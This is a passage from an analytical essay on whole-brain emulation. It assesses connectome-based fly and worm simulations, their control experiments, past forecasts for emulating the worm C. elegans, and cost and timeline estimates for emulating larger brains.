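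It matches the share of correct predictions that Shiu and colleagues reported in 2024 for the brain model without a body. None of their 164 predictions concerned walking, steering or finding food. Almost two-thirds came from the test of 106 cell types, where a high score was easy to get.

Another version of the announcement, on the website Human Progress, says the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That is probably its score on the 106-type test alone. Both figures describe the brain model that Eon started from. The fly in the video also needed trained walking controllers, a trained visual system and hand-chosen links, none of which are in Andregg's list of four ingredients. To measure the simulated fly's accuracy, someone would have to compare its movements with those of real flies in the same arena.

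Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

### Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber

The next demonstrations came from hobbyists. Google publicised the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord on Thursday 3 September 2026. By the following Monday, programmers were showing versions they had trained to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Others connected it to Minecraft, to a robot and to Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music, and one virtual fly traded cryptocurrency.

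Mineault looked for the source code behind these demonstrations, and most of those whose code he found lacked a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber fly's developer said that it had been overtrained on one track and could not play others. The fly also made little use of visual input. A program can memorise the movements for one track and play it without relying on vision.

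In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until the system played the game well. Mineault thought the connectome was irrelevant in these cases, because a good enough learning algorithm can make up for a network unrelated to the task. He still liked the public interest and thought it might lead to some real science.

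### A fly body with a worm's wiring

Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill of the University of Washington, with their colleagues, demonstrated this problem with a model they called a digital sphinx. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. The body sent sensory information to the worm network, and an artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. They trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, and they rewarded it for making the body move like a real fly.

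The sphinx, a simulated fly body controlled by a worm's wiring, walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the wiring cannot contain a program for walking on six of them, and the walking must have come from the training.

The worm's network only has to preserve enough information about the body for the translator to use. Suppose that the correct leg command is equal to one sensory signal, s₁, and that the network mixes it with a second signal, s₂. Two different wirings then work equally well:

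| | Wiring A | Wiring B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of neuron 1 | s₁ + s₂ | 2s₁ + s₂ |
| Activity of neuron 2 | s₁ − s₂ | s₂ |
| What the trained translator calculates | (neuron 1 + neuron 2) / 2 | (neuron 1 − neuron 2) / 2 |
| Command to the leg | s₁ | s₁ |
| Command after silencing neuron 2 | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | s₁ + s₂/2 |

Watching the leg cannot show which wiring is inside. Silencing neuron 2 can, as long as nobody retrains the translator afterwards.

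Brunton's team began the project in December 2025. Eon had approached Brunton and Tuthill about a collaboration early that year, but none followed. Brunton hurried to finish the preprint after Eon's video appeared, and told The Transmitter that it was a caution to the growing number of people who build such models. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said the preprint pointed to a necessary control, checking whether a randomly connected network can produce the same behaviour.

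Srinivas Turaga of Janelia thought any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's was. That seems right for walking, since Eon's controllers could already make the body walk, but it is less convincing for feeding. Sugar almost never activated the motor neuron MN9 in Shiu and colleagues' shuffled networks, so a shuffled version of Eon's fly would probably not eat.

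Lifelike behaviour does not require a connectome with a trained translator. In *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging*, Sakagiannis et al. (2026) built a simulated larva from modules for particular behaviours, from crawling to learning about smells. In its assessment, the journal called the evidence convincing because the model broadly reproduced the behaviour of real larvae, although it simplified their mechanics.

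### Does fly wiring help a trained fly?

Training makes the behaviour weaker evidence for the wiring, but researchers can still compare wirings if they train every version the same way. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with flybody in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They fixed their network's connections and synapse counts to those of the fly's brain. Training set nearly everything else: how the senses fed into the network, each neuron's properties, the rule for updating its activity, and the translation into movement. The network first learned to imitate an existing flybody controller and then improved through reinforcement learning.

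They trained three other networks for comparison and measured how far each fly's body pointed away from the intended direction:

| Network | Error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Rewired, with the same number of connections per neuron | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random connections | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

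The fly's wiring did best and learned fastest, so it seems to contain structure useful for controlling a fly's body. The rewired and random networks could have been at a disadvantage because all their connections had the same strength, but Jin and colleagues report that the fly's wiring still did best without its synapse counts.

Wiring can be useful in a simulated fly without working as it does in the animal. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, the same assumption that had stopped bitter taste from inhibiting feeding in Shiu's model. Their fly still walked well, probably because training compensated for that error. Their wiring diagram also ends at the neck, so the trained translator had to do the work of the nerve cord.

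### A fly that finds its food

Minnick and colleagues tried to avoid the sphinx's problem by not training any part of the system. They put their model of the female brain and nerve cord into NeuroMechFly and connected the two with fixed rules. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. They reached 30.25 sources on average, or 95 percent, compared with 5.8 when the connections were shuffled and 2.2 for a random walk at the same speed.

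The flies also needed their senses to reach the sources. When Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands and replayed them from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees, the flies reached only 2 percent of the sources. Flies with working senses reached 94 percent from the same position. This is a good test for a demonstration like the Beat Saber fly, because a fly performing a memorised sequence of movements would do just as well in the replay.

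But one of the fixed rules did much of the steering. In simplified form, it was

turn to the left = c × V × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

where c is a constant and V, the valence, is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. These neurons read the output of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. If V is positive the fly turns towards the smell, and if it is negative the fly turns away. The connectome supplied V, but the program compared the two sides.

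Muñoz Arias rebuilt this model to find out where the navigation came from. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 sources, which fell short of the standard Muñoz Arias had set for a faithful copy, though shuffling the wiring still had the same effect. With the steering rule off, the fly reached 1.9, no better than a random walk. Then Muñoz Arias fixed V at +1 whatever the network was doing:

| Network | Sources reached with its own V | Sources reached with V fixed at +1 |
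|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Kenyon cells and their output neurons removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

Once V was fixed, the wiring no longer mattered, and the original experiments also suggest this. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and set V to 1.44 by hand, the flies found every source in a smaller arena. They acknowledged that this did not show that the connectome computes the turn. In all 180 runs with the real wiring, the output neurons fired between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per time step, so the network probably supplied a nearly constant signal.

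Minnick and colleagues argue that once a modeller has fitted parameters, nobody can ask how much the wiring alone explains. Judging by their own model, leaving out training does not answer that question either, because a handwritten rule can serve the same function as a trained translator. Their view of fitting is also too strict, since Jin and colleagues partly answered the question by training each wiring separately and comparing the results.

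Minnick and colleagues also tested whether the model could learn, by weakening the Kenyon cells' output synapses whenever a simulated punishment accompanied an odour. This made V negative, and all 20 flies then avoided the odour's source. But punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, so the flies had not learned to connect the two. They learned the connection only in the version of the model with the weakened smell pathway, where few Kenyon cells fire without an odour.

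### What the wiring did without a walking program

Muñoz Arias also removed the walking programs and let the motor neurons drive the joints. Sugar on the proboscis made the proboscis extend in every run, with both the female and the male map. The leg resisted when a joint was pushed. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 versions of the body, including some with electric motors instead of muscles, so it depended little on the choice of muscle.

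The flies could not stand or walk. Their bodies stayed 0.75 to 0.86 millimetres above the ground, the height of a limp fly, whereas a standing fly's body would be at 1.1 to 1.5 millimetres. They tipped over on six legs. A body with simulated flight muscles tilted past 45 degrees in less than 0.3 seconds in the air, and only flybody's trained flight program kept it flying. The brain model could steer that program. Activating one descending neuron, DNa04, turned the fly towards the neuron's side at about 400 degrees a second.

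The missing coordination may depend on gap junctions, neuromodulators or true synaptic strengths, none of which the maps contain. The simulated body could also be the cause. In flight, it lost half its rotation within about half a wingbeat, while a real fly takes about two wingbeats, so the model nervous system was controlling a body that moves differently from a real fly's.

When the flies did walk, a separate walking program controlled them, and their speed ranged from 4.6 to 14 millimetres a second depending on the type of muscle or motor. A realistic walking speed is therefore poor evidence about the brain.

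Muñoz Arias shuffled the wiring at several levels to test which results depended on it. Shuffling connections across the whole nervous system stopped sugar from activating MN9, and shuffling only the synapse counts almost stopped it. Sugar still activated MN9 when connections were shuffled among neurons of the same type. Feeding in the model therefore depends on which types connect and how strongly, but not on the exact partners within a type.

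A handful of shuffled networks is a weak control. If the real wiring is no different from n shuffled ones, the chance that it gives either the highest or the lowest score is

2 / (n + 1)

At most levels, Muñoz Arias compared the real network with five shuffled ones. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would still give the highest or lowest result one time in three. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 39 shuffled networks. Muñoz Arias therefore looked for results that agreed across several kinds of shuffling and both maps.

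### Looking inside the model

Shuffling can show that a behaviour depends on the wiring, but the wiring may still produce it in a way no fly does. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argued in response to Eon that tests must examine the activity of circuits inside the model, such as those that generate rhythms. Muñoz Arias's leg circuits produced a rhythm in at most 5 percent of 4,320 runs when simulated as spiking networks. They oscillated 11 to 14 times a second when Muñoz Arias replaced the spikes with smoothly varying firing rates.

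The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposed a more specific test. In a real fly's compass circuit, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns, and the test is whether the same happens in Eon's fly. Eon's technical account does not report checking for this. The test would be difficult to pass by training the legs alone, because good walking does not require activity in those neurons. The sphinx could not pass it, because a worm has no corresponding ring.

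Silencing experiments should target the same neurons in the model and the animal, and include a control for the amount of damage. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body from their model, the simulated fly found none of the three sources in its arena. When they removed the same number of neurons at random, it still reached 2.55 sources on average, so the failure was specific to losing the mushroom body. The next step is to silence the same cells in living flies in a similar arena, and then to try an arena that nobody used when building the model.

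Comparing a simulated fly's neural activity with a living fly's can reveal errors that don't show in the simulation's behaviour. The simulated odour-seeking fly found 95 percent of its food, but during one recorded run, 77 percent of the neurons in its mushroom body were active, far more than an odour activates in a living fly.

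## How the forecasts compare with the results, and what is forecast now

By December 2026, the deadlines of all the early forecasts about the worm had passed. Two forecasts about larger brains are still open.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Deadline | What existed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | $1 million buys enough computing to run a honey bee's brain in real time | 2003 or 2017, depending on the price trend | No complete wiring diagram of any insect brain to run |
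| Dalrymple | 2011 | "Complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system, 76 percent | 8 June 2014 | Unfinished OpenWorm software, and calcium recordings of about 100 neurons |
| A LessWrong reader | 2011 | No whole-brain emulation of the worm, 90 percent | 2015 | No emulation |
| Dalrymple | 2011 | The same simulation, 99.8 percent | 1 January 2020 | An OpenWorm model with 302 neurons and mostly assumed electrical values |
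| Kaufman | 2011 | A simulation of the worm in about ten years | About 2021 | Better recordings, but no model with measured connection strengths |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation of simple mammals is possible | About 2030 to 2040 | Still open |
| Kaufman | 2011 | Nobody uploads a person this century | 2100 | Still open |

The forecast about computing has proved the most accurate. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a honey bee's brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Two H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, can do more than that and rent for about $4 an hour. This comparison ignores the time the chips spend moving data, but a lack of computing power is clearly not what has delayed insect emulation.

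### Scoring Dalrymple's probabilities

Two common scores for a probability forecast are the squared error and the log loss, and lower is better for both. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event that does not happen, the squared error is p² and the log loss is −ln(1 − p) nats.

| Forecast | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, 76 percent by 2014 | 0.76² ≈ 0.58 | −ln 0.24 ≈ 1.4 |
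| Dalrymple, 99.8 percent by 2020 | 0.998² ≈ 0.996 | −ln 0.002 ≈ 6.2 |
| The reader, 90 percent against by 2015 | 0.1² = 0.01 | −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 |
| Anyone who said 50 percent | 0.5² = 0.25 | −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.7 |

Both of Dalrymple's forecasts were wrong, and PredictionBook users judged them so. The first miss was unremarkable, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of 76 percent is wrong about one time in four. The second was much less likely, since forecasts made at 99.8 percent should be wrong only one time in 500.

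The two misses together give a loss of 6.2 nats. Adding their separate losses would count the first miss twice, because if nobody had simulated the worm by 2020, nobody had done so by 2014 either. Dalrymple's forecasts implied that, after the first miss, the chance of a second was 0.002/0.24, or about 0.8 percent. The second miss therefore adds 4.8 nats to the 1.4 from the first.

In 2011, one reader suggested subtracting 10 to 15 percentage points from technological forecasts. That would have lowered the 2020 forecast to between 85 and 90 percent. It would still have been a bad forecast, but its log loss would have been about 2 nats, a third of the actual figure.

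### Would a looser definition change the verdict?

Dalrymple never defined "complete functional simulation" precisely, so the verdict could depend on how one reads it.

| Possible meaning | June 2014 | January 2020 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program runs all the neurons and moves a body | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| A model predicts how every other neuron responds when one is stimulated | No | No | Partly, for the head |
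| A model reproduces all the worm's behaviour, including learning | No | No | No |

Dalrymple is very unlikely to have meant his 2020 forecast in the loosest sense, because he had argued against the kind of model that would make it correct. OpenWorm had such a model by then, with simulated neurons that could make a simulated body crawl.

Both forecasts were wrong under the second meaning, which is closest to his plan for Nemaload. By 2026 the linear model fitted to the Princeton data had come fairly close for the head, but about half of the worm's neurons are outside it.

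The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists what a minimal brain emulation must contain, but warns that meeting the list does not show that a model is accurate. For example, modWorm has 279 neurons, 93 percent of the worm's total, which is enough to count as "whole brain" under the survey's 90 percent rule, although nobody has measured most of the worm's connection strengths.

### What "no progress" missed

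The title of *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* fairly described worm simulations in 2021, but the review's conclusion that the technology for recording from living worms remained undeveloped was out of date. Within a week, Dalrymple pointed out in the comments that there had been "serious progress" in imaging the worm's whole nervous system, with the leading work in Shanghai, Hefei, Wuhan and Beijing. Michael Skuhersky, a PhD student in Boyden's laboratory, had also been working explicitly towards Nemaload's goal since 2020.

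Dalrymple could still find no published experiment that combined such imaging with the stimulation of single chosen cells, which he considered necessary for a working model. The Princeton group published one for the worm's head two years later. So the review appeared just as the data were starting to improve, and anyone who judged the field only by its simulations would have missed the improvement. The review's author added the corrections and later called the original research incomplete.

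Although pessimistic about emulating human brains, Kaufman had been too optimistic about the worm. In the same comments, Kaufman acknowledged having expected a worm upload by about 2021 and said the field was "nowhere near on track".

### Why the worm took so long

A lack of tools best explains the missed 2014 deadline. Biologists did not record activity across the worm's brain until 2013, NeuroPAL appeared in 2021, and the TWISP strain came later. Even with the $1 million it lacked, Nemaload would have had to invent much of this technology.

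Lack of effort explains more of the delay after 2014. If one or two month-long internships made up 3 to 8 percent of the world's effort from 2014 to 2017, as Dalrymple guessed, the total was

1 month / 0.08 ≈ 12 months, to 2 months / 0.03 ≈ 67 months

or between one and about five and a half person-years. Proofreading a single fly brain took 33.

Academic incentives help to explain why so few people tried, but they did not rule the work out. An ordinary university laboratory with ordinary grants produced the Princeton atlas, which addressed how well wiring predicts signals, a question that interests many neuroscientists. Combining such results into a complete model is less rewarding, and nobody was responsible for it. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm said in a 2021 interview that the project depended on other scientists' data and had no say in what they collected next. He wanted a central institute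 for the worm to bring the different specialists together.

The lack of an agreed test for successful emulation probably mattered less, because a laboratory can measure a synapse without one. Such a test might have helped to raise money, though, and it would have made the forecasts easier to score.

The biology was also harder than Dalrymple assumed. He expected worms to be almost identical, but their connections vary. The Princeton measurements also showed that the wiring diagram predicts signals poorly without fitted parameters, and that some signals bypass the synapses. More money in 2012 would have revealed these problems sooner but not solved them. They are the main reason good data from 2023 have not yet led to a complete model.

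### What the delay says about larger brains

Kaufman used the worm to estimate how long human emulation would take. The formula from November 2011 gave 250 years. Adding the five years by which the worm was overdue in 2026 raises this to

100 × (15 + 15) / 10 = 300 years

In 2021 Kaufman still reasoned this way. If someone convincingly uploaded a worm in 2042, Kaufman would expect a human upload to take at least another 58 years, and would see the long wait for the worm as a reason to expect a longer wait for people.

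A commenter objected with a comparison to rockets. Airliners first landed automatically in 1964, and SpaceX first landed a rocket upright after a launch to orbit in 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised such a landing by 1980 and failed, the failure would not have shown that the problem needed centuries. (Another reader noted that an experimental rocket, the DC-X, had landed upright in 1993 on a budget of $60 million.)

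The force of this objection depends on how hard people tried. Suppose emulating the worm is either easy, so that a serious attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, or hard, so that it has none. If someone certainly made a serious attempt, then the absence of a result is

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

times as likely if the problem is hard. If there was only a 10 percent chance that anyone made a serious attempt, the ratio is

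1 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 1.09

and the absence of a result is almost no evidence. With a few person-years of work between 2014 and 2017, the worm was closer to the second case.

Schons gives a different reason for discounting the worm, arguing that its twisting body makes it harder to record than some animals with many more neurons. Movement does make recording difficult, but Schons overstates the problem by writing that no current algorithm can follow the worm's postures, since software from Atanas and colleagues reliably tracked neurons in crawling worms.

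The delay between mapping a nervous system and building a predictive model of it clearly does not grow in proportion to the number of neurons. The fly has far more neurons than the worm, yet its complete brain map and a model that predicted the roles of many of its neurons both appeared in 2024. The first wiring-based model to predict the worm's signals well came 38 years after the worm's map, although the fly model faced easier tests.

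The worm is therefore poor evidence about when larger brains will be emulated, but it is better evidence about what a wiring diagram lacks. Like the worm's nervous system, larger brains have neuropeptides, unknown connection strengths and synapses that change with learning, and researchers will be able to record a smaller share of their neurons.

### The cost of a map and the size of the field

Mapping has improved much faster than recording. Schons's guide to brain emulation gives these costs per neuron, adjusted for inflation, for a map that people have proofread:

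| Map | Cost per neuron | Neurons | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | 302 | $5 million |
| Adult fly | $214 | 139,255 | $30 million |
| Larval zebrafish | $100 | 100,000 | $10 million |
| Any similar brain of a million neurons | $100 | 1,000,000 | $100 million |

The price fell 165-fold in about 39 years, equivalent to halving about every five years, though most of the fall came after software took over the tracing. The lower price does not apply to mammals, whose neurons are larger and more branched; in rodents the cost is still around $1,000 per neuron. The price also excludes recording the animal first and measuring how strong its synapses are.

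Few people work on the whole problem. In 2025 Zanichelli and his co-authors estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were dedicated to brain emulation, and no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields, though they acknowledge that the numbers are hard to determine. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after more than a decade, while the Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists.

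Funding is also shrinking in the United States. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the main federal programme for new neuroscience tools, fell from $680 million to $402 million in 2024 and by another $81 million in 2025. One $100 million emulation project would take almost a third of the 2025 budget.

### Brains under a million neurons: three to eight years

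Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, small fish and bees, could arrive "within the decade" and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They don't say whether this means by 2030 or within ten years. Schons expects a well-validated model in three to eight years, given about $100 million. Counting from October 2025, when the guide appeared, that means late 2028 to late 2033.

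Schons bases these dates on conversations with dozens of experts and on guesses from technological trends. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute also reported an estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, but left out the condition about funding. The estimate is not independent support, because the article draws on Schons and Anton Arkhipov, who both co-wrote the survey.

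The guide includes a budget for an insect:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One connectome with molecular labels | $1 million |
| 50 whole-brain recordings, with neurons activated or silenced | $25 million |
| Connectomes for the recorded animals | $50 million |
| Virtual body and some work on neuromodulators | $10 million |
| How connections grow and disappear | No estimate |
| How neuromodulators interact | No estimate beyond the work above |
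| Reserve | $15 million |
| **Total** | **About $100 million** |

The mapping line assumes a price that nobody has reached. Fifty connectomes for $50 million means $1 million per fly, or about $7 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, they would cost $700 million. The forecast relies heavily on AI to lower the price. Schons cites PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google, which should let a proofreader check about 80 times as much tissue per hour. If that holds in practice, $7 per neuron is plausible. If the price only kept halving every five years, it would take about 20 years to fall from $100 to $7.

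The recordings are a bigger problem. Schons estimates that the largest recording of a fly's brain to distinguish individual neurons covers about 1 percent of them, while the budget assumes 50 whole-brain recordings within three years. Researchers began the first paired dataset for a zebrafish in 2019. It has cost more than $10 million, and they are still proofreading the map. Later datasets should be quicker and cheaper, but three years looks too short for the whole project, and even eight would require a breakthrough in recording fly brains. The transparent zebrafish is a more realistic candidate.

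The two lines without a full estimate cover learning and neuromodulation, both of which Schons's definition of a faithful emulation requires. So $100 million might buy a well-tested fly model that cannot learn. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals. They would represent a typical fly and could not pass Kaufman's test with trained animals.

Some of the forecasters have a stake in the field. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Philip Shiu, one of the five authors, holds equity in Eon Systems, and that Schons owns the company that coordinated the survey. Forecasts from people who would not benefit from new investment would be a useful check on these estimates.

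Forecasts for mammals have hardly changed since 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulations of simple mammals in the 2030s and of humans before mid-century. If emulations of smaller brains succeed, Schons's optimistic guess is a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Sandberg and Bostrom based their dates on the price of computing, while Schons based his on the difficulty of collecting data, with a margin of error of 20 to 50 years for humans.

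Organisations in the field have mostly set targets for mapping nervous systems. E11 Bio, a non-profit that labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, wants to make proofreading largely unnecessary. Leading figures behind the method have suggested that it could produce several mouse connectomes in three years for $150 million. Schons budgets $300 million to $500 million for several. Success would produce wiring diagrams, which can still be far from emulations, as the worm shows.

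### How much AI could speed up the work

Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue, which is limited by the speed of chemical processes. Suppose an eight-year project is half laboratory work and half analysis. If AI made the analysis instantaneous, the project would still take four years. To save more time, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments, for example by choosing more informative ones, or replace some with accurate simulations.

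A memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, relies on AI much more. It concerns human brains, and its author made many of the calculations with the AI model Claude. The author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, probably within five to ten years. Without it, human emulation would be decades away. With it, emulation could follow in about a year or somewhat longer, limited by steps that have to happen largely in sequence:

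1. Work out the rules by which neurons change with experience, which takes 3 to 12 months. Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
2. Scan and emulate at least one mouse and compare its behaviour with the real animal's, which takes 2 to 4 months.
3. Scan a human brain, which takes another 2 to 4 months.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author calls about six months very optimistic and thinks more than 12 is more realistic. The memo gives no date for a fly emulation, but its reasoning suggests that it could come sooner, since it wouldn't require scanning a human brain.

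The first step is the most uncertain because nobody knows how many measurements it requires. The memo's estimates range from $100 million for a million measurements to $5–10 billion for 100 million. The author also sets a higher standard than Schons. The author thinks a model with fixed synapses, like most existing ones, might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but a copy of a person must keep learning without turning into someone else. Part of the disagreement about dates comes from different assumptions about AI and spending, since the memo's fastest schedule also needs about $10 billion of equipment.

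### What forecasting sites predict

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has several relevant questions. *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded*, which opened in 2020, is to be judged by top computational neuroscientists. *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025*, from 2023, refers to a focused research organisation (FRO) that appears to be the one Haspel and colleagues proposed. Two more forecasts appear on the page for *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021), a question about maps on the scale of a mouse brain.

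| What counts as success | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, top computational neuroscientists accept that someone has uploaded the worm | 33 percent (October 2025) | 115 |
| A digital worm reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour with at least 90 percent accuracy | Median date 2063 | 10 |
| Before 2031, a model predicts what every worm neuron does when one is stimulated, if the project got funding by 2025 | 25 percent (December 2023) | 16 |
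| By June 2031, someone publishes an exascale connectome | 58 percent | 27 |

The first two forecasts are compatible only if an upload can satisfy experts long before it reproduces everything a worm does. The third probably no longer applies, because its funding condition seems not to have been met. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and his co-authors knew of no focused research organisation for the worm. None of the questions specifies how much AI help to assume.

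The 33 percent also looks too high. In December 2024 the forecast for the same question was 30 percent, with five years left. If the chance of success were the same every year, ten months without an upload should have lowered the forecast to about 26 percent, but it rose by three points, although only three more people had made a forecast. Uploading a worm successfully would require measurements from the half of its nervous system that the Princeton atlas does not cover, and by December 2026 nobody had announced a funded project to collect them.
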